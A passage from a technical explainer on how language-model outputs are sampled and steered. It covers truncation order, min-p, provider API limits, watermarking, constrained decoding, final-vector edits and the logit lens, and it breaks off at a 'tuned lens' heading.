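Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones whether it runs before or after. The order can change which tokens top-p keeps, because top-p depends on the probabilities themselves. Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and $p = 0.9$. If the software applies the temperature first, "cat" and "dog" together hold 0.93 of the probability, so top-p removes "the". If it applies top-p first, "cat" and "dog" hold only 0.81, so top-p keeps "the", which has a probability of 0.07 after the temperature is applied.

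Both orders are in use. By default, llama.cpp, a program often used to run models on personal computers, truncates first and applies the temperature last. At high temperatures, this order can keep fewer tokens. With temperature 2 and min-p 0.1, Transformers, which applies the temperature first, keeps all four tokens and gives "run" a probability of 0.10, while llama.cpp removes "run" before applying the temperature.

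The order of the truncation rules also matters. If top-k with $k = 2$ runs before top-p with $p = 0.5$, only "cat" survives, because top-k has scaled its probability up to 0.52. If top-p runs first, the probability of "cat" is still below 0.5, so "dog" stays too. The same settings can therefore produce different text in programs that apply the rules in different orders, so the order is worth checking when copying settings between them.

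### The evidence for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in 2024 in *Turning Up the Heat*. They argued that top-p lets in too many poor tokens at high temperatures, and that a cut-off based on the most likely token's probability keeps the text coherent while still allowing variety. Their evidence came from reasoning benchmarks, creative-writing comparisons judged by a language model, and ratings from human readers. They reported better quality and diversity than with top-p. Several popular inference programs adopted the method.

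Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reanalyzed this evidence in 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the human study had left out part of the data collected and used statistical tests incorrectly. In their reanalysis, min-p did not beat the other samplers on quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a new human study, but Schaeffer and his coauthors argue that it also failed to show an advantage. On the benchmarks, min-p's lead disappeared when every sampler got the same amount of tuning.

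The critique removes the reason for expecting min-p to be better than top-p, but it doesn't show that min-p is worse. Min-p remains one reasonable cut-off among several. The tuning result is especially important when comparing samplers, because a new method with a well-chosen setting will often beat an old one at its default.

### What the providers still offer

People who run open-weight models have all of these controls, but customers of closed models have fewer than they used to. As of October 2026, OpenAI's reference still lists temperature (0 to 2), top-p, logit bias and the two repetition penalties. It doesn't list top-k or min-p, and it marks the setting for a reproducible random seed as deprecated. OpenAI advises customers to change temperature or top-p but not both, and warns that support for the settings differs between models, especially the newer reasoning models.

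Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if temperature, top-p or top-k is set to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation. All three settings can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). On Amazon's cloud, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a temperature of 1.0 or a top-p of 0.99, but not both in one request, and it does not accept top-k, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also fixed temperature and top-p on its Kimi K2.6 model.

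Controls over the format have remained more widely available. OpenAI accepts a JSON schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must contain, and lets customers define their own grammar for the input to a tool. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* directs customers who need valid JSON to structured outputs or strict tool use.

The provider can also use the draw to watermark generated text. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 support this, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. In the general scheme that Raschka describes in *Claude text watermarking*, a secret key and the most recent tokens determine pseudo-random scores for the candidates, and the sampler favours candidates with good scores. No single choice stands out, but over many tokens the choices form a pattern that is very unlikely to arise by chance. Anthropic notes that text from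 the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the customer has changed temperature, top-p or top-k.

Many interfaces also report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen token and its most likely alternatives. OpenAI returns up to 20 per position. These values usually describe the distribution before the sampler changes it. Moslonka and colleagues point out that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used inference program, typically compute them from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1. If the sampler draws "the" at temperature 0.5, the reported value is −1.86, the logarithm of 0.16, although the token's probability of being drawn was only 0.07.

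That suits someone who wants to know how uncertain the model was, but it misleads someone who adds up the reported values to find how likely the sampler was to produce a text, or who uses them to check whether a setting took effect. OpenAI's reference doesn't specify whether the reported values include a customer's logit bias. A customer can find out by sending the same prompt with and without a large bias and comparing the values.

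### Letting the output projection choose the tokens

Basis-aware truncation, introduced in the 2023 paper *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, can drop a token and keep a less probable one, which top-k, top-p and min-p cannot do. It uses the softmax bottleneck, the limit on which distributions the output projection can express, to identify which tokens must really be possible given the model's imperfect prediction.

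An ordinary probability cut-off can prevent a sampler from drawing impossible tokens, but it also rejects many possible ones. Write $\hat p$ for the model's distribution and $p^*$ for the true one, and suppose the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than $\delta$. Then $\hat p_j \ge e^{-\delta} p^*_j$ for every token $j$. If token $i$ is impossible, the other tokens' true probabilities add up to 1, so their predicted probabilities add up to at least $e^{-\delta}$. Therefore $\hat p_i \le 1 - e^{-\delta}$, and a sampler that rejects every token with predicted probability at or below this bound never draws an impossible one.

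The output projection supplies extra information. As the previous section showed, the gradient that reaches the final vector is $W_U^\top$ times the difference between the predicted and target distributions. If training has found the best final vector for a context, that gradient is zero, and leaving the final normalisation aside,

$$W_U^\top p^* = W_U^\top \hat p$$

This gives $d$ equations that the true distribution must satisfy. To test token $i$, the software looks for a distribution $p$ that satisfies these equations with $p_i = 0$ and $p_j \le e^{\delta}\hat p_j$ for all $j$. If no such distribution exists, the true probability of token $i$ must be above zero, and the sampler accepts the token. If one exists, the sampler rejects the token and draws again. All the conditions are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can do the search.

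The paper's toy example has three tokens and a final vector with a single entry. The rows of the projection are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the model predicts probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The value of $e^\delta$ is 1.9. The average of the rows, weighted by the predicted probabilities, is about 0.585, and weighting them by the true probabilities must give the same average.

The sampler rejects the first token, which has probability 0.33, because that token could be impossible. Its row, 0.55, lies between the other two. Probabilities of 0 for the first token, 0.70 for the second and 0.30 for the third give the right average and stay within the bounds. The third token must be possible, because leaving it out would require a probability of 0.78 for the first, above its bound of 0.63. The sampler therefore keeps the third token, although it is only half as probable as the first. A plain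 cut-off with the same $\delta$ would be at 0.47 and would keep only the second token.

The reason is that a model with one number to set can't raise the second and third tokens without also raising the one between them. Some or all of the 0.33 may be a by-product of this constraint. In a real model, the same thing can happen to any token whose row resembles a mixture of other candidates' rows.

Finlayson and four colleagues tested their method on GPT-2. The full search took more than a minute per token. Keeping only about 20 of the equations cut this to roughly a second, and skipping the search for tokens probable enough to pass anyway brought the average to about 0.1 seconds. They scored the output with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text. At settings close to always taking the top token, the method scored 87.8 against 85.0 for its plain counterpart on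 the smallest GPT-2, and 89.6 against 87.1 on the largest. At each sampler's best settings, no method scored highest on every model size. Human readers preferred the new method by 48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another.

Restoring more of the equations raised the score on the largest GPT-2, which suggests that the projection carries useful information about bad tokens. But the proof assumes that the model has found the best final vector for every context, which no real model has done. At some cautious settings, one variant rejected every token. The method remains a demonstration that a sampler can get information from $W_U$ that it can't get from the probabilities.

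### Steering with word counts

The controls described so far make text more or less random. Steering text towards a particular property requires knowing which tokens to favour. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, a method that identifies these tokens from word counts in labelled texts, such as news articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers.

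For each token, let $a$ be its count in the target texts and $A$ the total number of tokens there, and let $b$ and $B$ be the same for all the other texts, with a small amount of smoothing added to each. The token's score is the difference in log-odds, divided by an estimate of its standard error:

$$\frac{\log\dfrac{a}{A-a} - \log\dfrac{b}{B-b}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{a}+\dfrac{1}{b}}}$$

The division keeps rare tokens from getting extreme scores by chance. "People" tops the list for elementary articles, "Thanks" for polite requests and "why" for impolite ones.

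While the model writes, the software takes the 100 most probable next tokens, picks the 50 with the highest scores and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by 4.5. If the favoured tokens held half the probability before, they now hold 82%. That is a strong push, although every favoured token was already among the model's 100 most probable.

An and colleagues compared SWAI with prompting and with GeDi and DExperts, two methods from 2021 that use extra trained models to compute their adjustments. GPT-4o judged whether each text had the intended property. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

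| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

The large gain on reading level is measured against a weak baseline. An and colleagues used the base versions of the Llama models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Telling such a model to paraphrase an article "at an elementary level" does little, and the baseline's 37% is close to what guessing among three levels would give. The prompts also barely changed the share of words typical of each level. The experiment shows that word counts can steer a base model, but not how much they would add to a well-worded prompt for a model trained to follow instructions.

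The word scores matter. When An and colleagues shuffled them among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 percentage points. When they used the scores for advanced text to aim for elementary text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The strength of the bias also matters. On reading level, a bias of 1.5 gave the 84.5% in the table, while a bias of 1.0 gave 64.7%, and biases of 2.0 and 2.5 also did worse than 1.5. Because the 84.5% is the best of four settings on the same dataset, it probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat.

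Three human readers recognised the intended level less often than GPT-4o did. They were right 78% of the time for elementary texts, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 texts per level.

On politeness, SWAI's accuracy came with less natural text. It raised perplexity from 18.6 to 25.9, while DExperts lowered it. In a further test, on toxic language, SWAI had slightly higher accuracy than DExperts (78.3% against 76.9%) but a lower F1 score (0.55 against 0.59), a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

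An and colleagues list no metric that checks whether a rewritten article kept its meaning, and a bias on words does not take meaning into account. One of their elementary samples states that rainforests do not exist only in Africa, then that there are others in other parts of Africa. In the word scores for toxic text, "women" and "black" score high, as insults do, because they occur more often in the toxic examples. A bias built from such counts makes these two words more likely in harmless sentences too.

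SWAI needs the top 100 logits at every step, so it suits open-weight models and companies that run their own closed models. OpenAI's customers can set a fixed bias on listed tokens, but the bias applies to the whole answer, and they cannot limit it to tokens that already fit the context.

### A valid text is not always a likely one

Masks can guarantee a property of the output, such as valid JSON. At every step, software masks each token that could not lead to a valid text. The output then always parses, but it may be a text that would be very rare even among the valid ones the model writes without a mask.

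Suppose a program must return one sentence that ends in a question mark. The model starts with "The" 90% of the time, and 1% of the sentences it begins that way are questions. It starts with "Why" 10% of the time, and those are always questions. Some questions begin with "The", so a mask can't exclude the word and removes nothing until the end of the sentence, where it blocks the full stop. As a result, 90% of outputs still begin with "The", and most of those are statements with a question mark attached.

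What one usually wants is the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts. If $C$ stands for the constraint and $x_{<t}$ for the text so far, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, C) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(C \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$$

The last factor is the chance that the text will satisfy the constraint if the model writes $x_t$ and then continues as usual. A mask rounds this chance up to 1 whenever it is above zero. In the example, the correct weights are $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ for "The" and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for "Why", so "The" should start only 8% of the outputs.

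Similarly, applying temperature at each step differs from applying it to whole texts. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, and another has a probability of 0.4 and a single continuation. With a temperature of 0.5 at each step, the first opening is picked 69% of the time. Applying the same temperature to whole texts means squaring the probabilities of the eleven complete texts and rescaling them, which gives the first opening a probability of only 18%.

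The simplest exact alternative to masking is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid text. In the example, about 11% of the texts are valid, so getting one takes nine attempts on average. A long answer in a strict format may take millions of attempts.

Weighting takes less computation when most texts would fail. The software generates many texts with the mask on and weights each by the product, over all steps, of the probability $P(S_t)$ that the permitted tokens had before masking. In the example, a thousand outputs would include about 900 that start with "The", with an average weight of 0.01, and 100 that start with "Why", each with a weight of 1. Picking one output in proportion to its weight gives a text starting with "The" with probability 9/109, which is the correct 8%. Computing the weights requires the full distribution at each step, which a list of 20 log-probabilities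 can't always provide. Sequential Monte Carlo methods apply the same weights during generation and replace low-weight partial texts with copies of high-weight ones. This saves a lot of computation when the mask removes probability early, but none in the example, where the mask removes probability only at the last token.

One can also estimate the missing factor directly. A 2021 method by Yang and Klein, cited by An and colleagues, trains a separate classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the desired property, then reweights the next token accordingly. The quality of the result depends on the classifier. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) gets its estimates from the model's own earlier attempts. The software records how much probability the mask removed after each opening and lowers the weight of that opening the next time. In a real grammar with many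 continuations, the estimates take many samples from the same prompt to improve, so the first answer is the same as with plain masking.

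## Changing the final vector just before the projection

Editing the final vector changes the logits, but it cannot produce every possible combination of logit changes, because the vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. It is useful because one direction can represent a property shared by many tokens, such as the past tense or the French language. Using a logit bias instead would require listing those tokens one by one.

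### Logit bias and temperature as edits to the vector

Write $x = \mathrm{norm}(h)$ for the normalised final vector, so that the logits are $z = W_U x$. Adding a vector $v$ to $x$ gives

$$W_U(x + v) = z + W_U v$$

Because $W_U v$ does not depend on $x$, adding $v$ changes the logit of token $i$ by the same amount, $w_i \cdot v$, in every context. This has the same effect as setting a bias for each token in the vocabulary. Dividing $x$ by a number $T$ gives $W_U(x/T) = z/T$, the logits used for sampling at temperature $T$.

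*SLOT* (2025) trains a separate vector for each prompt and adds it to the final vector at every position of the answer. Applying the vector takes only $d$ additions per token. Multiplying the trained vector by $W_U$ shows how it changes each token's score. For mathematical problems, the trained vectors lowered the scores of numbers and of common function words such as "should" and "will".

Software that alters the output of the last layer acts before the final normalisation, and there the equivalence with a fixed bias breaks down. Let $r(h)$ be the root mean square of the entries of $h$. With RMSNorm, the edited logits are

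$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h+v) = \frac{r(h)}{r(h+v)}\left(z + \frac{W_U(\gamma \odot v)}{r(h)}\right)$$

The bias is now divided by $r(h)$, so it is weaker when the final vector is long. The factor in front rescales all the logits, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of $r(h+v)/r(h)$. Both the bias and the temperature vary with the context.

If the model in the four-token example normalises every vector to length $\sqrt5$, then $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$ both become $(2, 1)$, so the unedited model makes the same prediction in both contexts. Adding $(0, 1)$ before the normalisation raises the probability of "the" from 0.16 to 0.30 in the first context but only to 0.23 in the second.

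The normalisation also limits the effect of a very large vector. As $v$ grows, the normalised sum approaches the direction of $v$, and in this example the probability of "the" levels off at 0.61. Adding the same vector after the normalisation would push that probability towards 1, so this is the better place to add it when a predictable bias is needed.

### Biases that no vector can produce

Every fixed edit to $x$ is a logit bias, but most logit biases are not edits to $x$. A list of biases $b$ has an equivalent edit only if

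$$b = W_U v + c\,\mathbf{1}$$

for some vector $v$ and some constant $c$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The constant is free because the softmax ignores it. The biases must therefore lie in the column space of $W_U$ (the weighted sums of its $d$ columns), apart from that constant.

Suppose we want to raise the logit of "the" by 1 and leave the other tokens alone. The natural choice for $v$ is the token's own row, $(0, 1)$, added after the normalisation. This raises the logit of "the" by 1, but it also raises "dog" by 0.3 and "run" by 0.5, because their rows have positive second entries. The probabilities of "cat", "dog", "the" and "run" become 0.30, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.04, so "dog" becomes the top token. An ordinary logit bias of 1 on "the" gave 0.33, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.03.

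Choosing $v$ more carefully doesn't solve the problem. The only vector that raises "the" by exactly 1 relative to both "cat" and "dog" is $(-3, -2)$. It lowers "cat" and "dog" by 3 and "the" by 2, but raises "run" by 0.5, so "run" becomes the most likely token, with probability 0.48.

Real models have far more than two dimensions, but still far fewer than they would need to give each token a separate bias. The vector that comes closest, by squared error, to adding a bias of 1 to one token and 0 to the rest gives the chosen token only $d/V$, averaged over all choices of token. That is about 1/18 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1/102 in Gemma 3 4B. Scaling the vector up until the token gets its full 1 also scales up the unwanted changes to other tokens. For a typical token in Gemma 3 4B, these changes would then average about 0.02 per token, which is negligible if they are spread evenly. But they tend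 to fall on tokens whose rows are similar to the chosen token's, and those are often its competitors.

Hard masks are out of reach too. A final vector of finite length gives every token a positive probability.

An edit to the final vector, like a logit bias, affects later tokens only through the token that the sampler draws, because no layer remains to turn the edited vector into keys and values.

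### How far an edit moves the distribution

Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects on the probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that the distance between two final vectors should reflect the difference between the predictions they produce. For a small edit $\delta$ to $x$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately

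$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, p_{x+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H\, \delta$$

where

$$H = \sum_i p_i\,(w_i - \mu)(w_i - \mu)^\top, \qquad \mu = \sum_i p_i w_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average of the rows of $W_U$, weighted by the current probabilities. The Fisher information matrix $H$ is the covariance of the rows under the same weights. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, writes it equivalently as $W_U^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W_U$.

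The edit changes the logit of token $i$ by $w_i \cdot \delta$, and $\delta^\top H \delta$ is the variance of those changes under the current prediction. An edit that raises the logits of all the likely tokens equally produces no variance and leaves the prediction unchanged. Adding $(0, 1)$ in the example changes the four logits by 0, 0.3, 1 and 0.5. The variance is 0.116, so the estimated divergence is half that, 0.058, while the exact divergence is 0.066.

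Since $H$ depends on the prediction, the same edit has a larger effect in some contexts than in others. When the model gives one token nearly all the probability, the weighted rows hardly vary, so $H$ is close to zero and a modest edit has little effect. Picozzi and *FishBack* (2026) carry $H$ back through the network to measure edits at inner layers.

Averaging the final vectors from two contexts also averages their logits, so each token's new probability is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i\,p'_i}$. A token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 gets 0.03 before rescaling, less than the 0.1 for a token with 0.1 in both contexts. In a test by Park and colleagues, "Paris" and "Berlin", each likely in only one of two contexts, lost most of their probability halfway between the two vectors, while shared continuations such as "the" and "called" gained. Averaging the two values of $\mu$ instead, and finding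 a final vector that produces that average, keeps the options from both contexts and comes as close to a mixture of the two distributions as a single final vector can.

### Why adding a probe direction disturbs other tokens

People often look for a useful direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the vector:

$$P(\text{target} \mid x) = \sigma(\beta \cdot x + b)$$

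Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is the direction the probe has learned. The usual next step is to add a multiple of $\beta$ to $x$, which raises the probe's output. But $\beta$ was fitted to distinguish vectors, and the direction that best distinguishes two predictions may not be a good direction to move $x$.

The four-token example shows this even with a perfect probe. The log-odds of "dog" against "cat" are $(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}) \cdot x$, so $\beta = (-0.2, 0.3)$ measures them without error. But adding $\beta$ to $x$ changes the logits of "cat", "dog", "the" and "run" by −0.2, −0.07, 0.3 and 0.25. "Dog" gains on "cat" only because its logit falls less, and both lose to "the" and "run", which are unrelated to the choice.

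Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which moves the average row instead of the vector. It looks for a new vector $x'$ such that

$$\mu(x') = \mu(x) + t\beta$$

for some number $t$. The table compares the two methods when each makes "dog" 1.5 times as probable as "cat".

| Method | Normalised vector | cat | dog | the | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (2, 1) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
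| Adding $\beta$ to the vector | (1.22, 2.17) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Dual steering | (4.34, 4.25) | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.004 |

Direct addition makes "the" the most likely token. Dual steering makes "dog" the most likely and changes the whole distribution about a third as much, with a KL divergence of 0.10 compared with 0.30. It still affects "the" and "run", because two numbers are too few to keep both unchanged.

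### What the theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering is optimal under two assumptions. They divide the vocabulary into neutral tokens, such as "friend", and pairs that differ only in the target property, such as "father" and "mother". The off-target distribution counts each pair as a single outcome, so moving probability from "father" to "mother" does not change it.

The theorem assumes that the probe is exact, so that the property's probability depends on $x$ only through $\beta \cdot x$. It also assumes that the property divides every pair in the same proportion. For example, if "mother" has 70% of its pair's total probability, "aunt" has 70% of the total for "aunt" and "uncle". Among the vectors for which $\beta \cdot x$ has a chosen value $c$, any vector whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction satisfies the dual steering equation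 and changes the off-target distribution least.

The proof splits the divergence into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = P_0(\text{pairs})\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{property}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{off-target})$$

$P_0(\text{pairs})$ is the total probability of the paired tokens before the edit. If $\beta \cdot x$ is fixed at $c$ and the probe is exact, the property term is the same for every candidate vector, so minimising the whole divergence minimises the off-target part. The "cat" and "dog" example meets both assumptions because it has a single pair.

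The software finds the new vector in many small steps. A small step $\Delta x$ changes $\mu$ by about $H\,\Delta x$, so at each step the software solves $H\,\Delta x = \varepsilon\beta$ for a small $\varepsilon$ and then recomputes $H$. This fails when nearly all the probability is on a few tokens. If those are "father" and "uncle", $H$ describes only the variation between those two words, and no small step leads towards "mother". Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. In such cases, the steps first spread the probability over more tokens, and the path can turn towards "mother" once it has some probability.

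### Results on Gemma-3-4B

Park and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B with over 300 token pairs. The target changes included verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains", and language, from English to French. They took final vectors from 10,000 web texts and kept those where the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of the pairs and together held at least 70% of the probability. They computed each probe direction from the difference between the averages of two groups of contexts, using either the vectors $x$ or the average rows $\mu$.

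Both methods brought the target property close to certainty, but direct addition often moved probability to unrelated tokens along the way. In one context ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", it temporarily gave a large share of the probability to the token "to", while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In the English-to-French test, dual steering did better on all three measures of side effects: the total probability of the pairs, the divergence of the off-target distribution and changes in the ranking of its outcomes.

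Dual steering's advantage over direct addition depends on how the direction is built. When the direction was the difference between average vectors $x$, direct addition also kept the pairs' total probability fairly steady and the off-target divergence low for several properties, though it could still change the ranking. The probe assumption also failed in practice, since vectors produced by dual steering usually gave the target property a lower probability than natural contexts did at the same value of $\beta \cdot x$.

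These tests covered only single predictions, so they don't show how dual steering affects a whole generated text. Dual steering also takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues calculate $H$ from only the 20,000 most likely tokens and use at most 20 rounds of an approximate solver, but by a rough count each step still takes about half as much arithmetic as the model needs to produce a token. A path of 100 steps would make generation dozens of times slower.

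Someone with a list of pairs and access to the logits can make the ideal edit directly by keeping each pair's total probability fixed and changing only how it is divided within the pair. This requires no probe or steps, and the column space of $W_U$ does not limit it. Dual steering makes more sense for someone who has a reliable probe but can't list the tokens it should affect.

### What training finds at the last layer

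One can also train a vector to improve the model's answers instead of deriving it from a probe. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. In each run, they froze the model and trained one vector, which they added to the residual stream at every position after one chosen layer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama3.1-8B-It, which has 32. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, either sampling at temperature 1 or always taking the top token.

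| Change to the model | Qwen, temperature 1 | Qwen, top token | Llama, temperature 1 | Llama, top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector after the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector after the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Training all the weights | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

On Qwen, the last-layer vector achieved about half the gain of full training at temperature 1. An edit at this point can only favour some tokens over others, so Sinii and colleagues multiplied the vector by the output projection to see which tokens it favoured, and the best match was "To". They also compared probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were for "To" as the first token of the answer.

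The vector acts at every position, but its effect is concentrated on the first token because a bias adds much more probability to a plausible token than to a very unlikely one. A bias of 2 raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.65, but a probability of 0.0001 only to 0.0007. "To" is a plausible way to begin a solution but an unlikely continuation at most later positions.

If the vector helps mainly by changing the first token, adding that token to the prompt should help nearly as much. Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt and ran the original Qwen model without the vector. Its score rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. So anyone who can choose how the answer begins can get most of this benefit without access to the model's vectors.

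Llama's vector was less tied to any one token. It favoured words such as "final" and "Step", and it mainly raised the probability of "Step" at the start of the answer. Its small gain at temperature 1 disappeared when the sampler always took the top token, although appending "Step" to the prompt still helped. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later steps of the solution because it cannot be limited to the first position.

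They also measured how vectors at different layers of Qwen change the hidden vector at the end of the network. For each layer, they averaged this change over many tokens, then compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages for any two layers before the last had a similarity of at least 0.75, but the last layer's average had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

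Vectors at the earlier layers seem to do more than add a common logit bias. If such a bias explained their benefit, training at the last layer could have found it too and should have scored about as well. But most earlier layers scored between 35 and 40 on Qwen at temperature 1, well above the last layer's 29.4. The change they produce also varies between tokens. For a vector after layer 16, counting from 0, the change at a single token had a typical similarity of 0.70 to the average change. The remaining layers evidently adapt the edit to the context, which a fixed vector at the end cannot do.

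Layers 23 and 24 were exceptions. Vectors placed after them scored only about 21, and Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation at the entrance to layer 25. A vector trained just after that normalisation did about as well as one placed after layer 25. Normalisation can therefore weaken an edit inside the network as well as at its end.

The vector trained at the second-to-last layer owes much of its benefit to the one layer that follows it. When Sinii and colleagues added this vector after the last layer instead, its benefit on Qwen fell to roughly that of the last-layer vector. When they added it midway through the last layer, after attention but before the feed-forward half, it kept over half its gain. A new vector trained at that midpoint scored 38.8, slightly more than the 36.9 in the table, so the feed-forward half alone was enough to turn a fixed vector into a more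 useful edit.

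## Reading an intermediate layer with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Later layers change the effect of an edit to an intermediate layer, so anyone making such an edit needs some idea of what the hidden vectors at that layer represent. The simplest way to get one is to apply the output projection directly to those vectors, skipping the remaining layers.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the hidden vector $h_l$ after layer $l$ and puts it through the model's own last steps:

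$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The logit lens needs no training. Applying it at every layer gives a series of distributions $q_l$, ending with the model's next-token distribution, $p$. Each distribution has tens of thousands of probabilities, too many to inspect individually, so people usually record the top token, the rank of the token that the model finally puts first, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l)$. The top token is the easiest to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the final top token is ranked just below it. The rank does show this, and the divergence compares the full distributions.

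In the four-token example, the final vector was $(2, 1)$ and "cat" ranked first with a probability of 0.42. Suppose the vector one layer earlier was $(1, 2)$. The lens then gives a probability of 0.17 to "cat", 0.26 to "dog", 0.47 to "the" and 0.10 to "run". At this layer, "the" ranks first and "cat" third, and the divergence from the final distribution is 0.33. The last layer adds $(1, -1)$, which moves "cat" to first and reduces the divergence to zero.

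### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, hidden vectors of 1,600 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model uses the same matrix to look up embeddings and as its output projection, so each token corresponds to the same vector at both ends of the network.

The lens distributions usually came close to the final one well before the last layer. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, and sometimes a word of the right kind. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the leading candidates. In the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the lens continued "an aut" with "oreceptor" at earlier layers and "oregressive" at later ones. After "175", it gave "million" before the model's final prediction, a comma (the actual text had "billion").

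The input token, on the other hand, seemed to disappear after a single layer, when the lens distribution was already closer to the model's final output than to the input. Readers of the post objected that KL divergence is not a distance, so a large value at the first layer doesn't show a long jump. In an addendum, nostalgebraist also measured the divergence in the other direction and found a much smaller jump. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,000 tokens.

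One test text explained what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then began a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, the lens kept ranking it unusually high. A plausible explanation is that attention copied the word from there late in the computation. If so, reading one position with the lens can miss information that the model has stored at another and is about to use.

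### Why it works, and why it need not

The post gives two reasons why the inner layers often produce vectors that suit the output projection, even though training does not require them to. First, a layer adds to the vector it receives, so by default the vector passes through in its old form. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. As a rough illustration, one change of size 10 adds a penalty of 100, while ten changes of size 1 add a total of 10.

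Both are tendencies, and a model could compute the same function without them. Suppose a layer rotates $(2, 1)$ by 90 degrees to $(-1, 2)$, and the next layer rotates it back before doing anything else. No information is lost and the output doesn't change. But between the two layers, the lens gives "the" a probability of 0.57 and ranks "cat" last with 0.03.

Rotating the whole residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues described, does not affect the lens, because $W_U$ rotates with the vectors. They did not consider normalisation, but *QuaRot* (2024) shows that the rotation also works with RMSNorm once the learned weights $\gamma$ are moved into the neighbouring matrices. With LayerNorm, fewer rotations work, because subtracting the mean singles out one direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The lens fails only when a layer's representation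 differs from the one the output projection was trained to decode.

In practice, it often differs. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared how the entries of the hidden vectors vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B. The further apart two layers were, the less these patterns matched, and the final layer often differed sharply from those before it. A few entries also had very large variance at some layers but not at others.

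The plain logit lens worked badly on several model families. Its output on GPT-Neo was so uninformative that in 2021 nostalgebraist tried a version that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers between it and the one being read. Even that version gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the plain lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers.

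Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens favours certain tokens at a given layer, whatever the text is about. This bias is harder to notice because it can be present even when the tokens look sensible. They averaged the lens distribution over a large set of texts and compared it with the average of the model's final distributions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the final distributions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

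### The tuned lens

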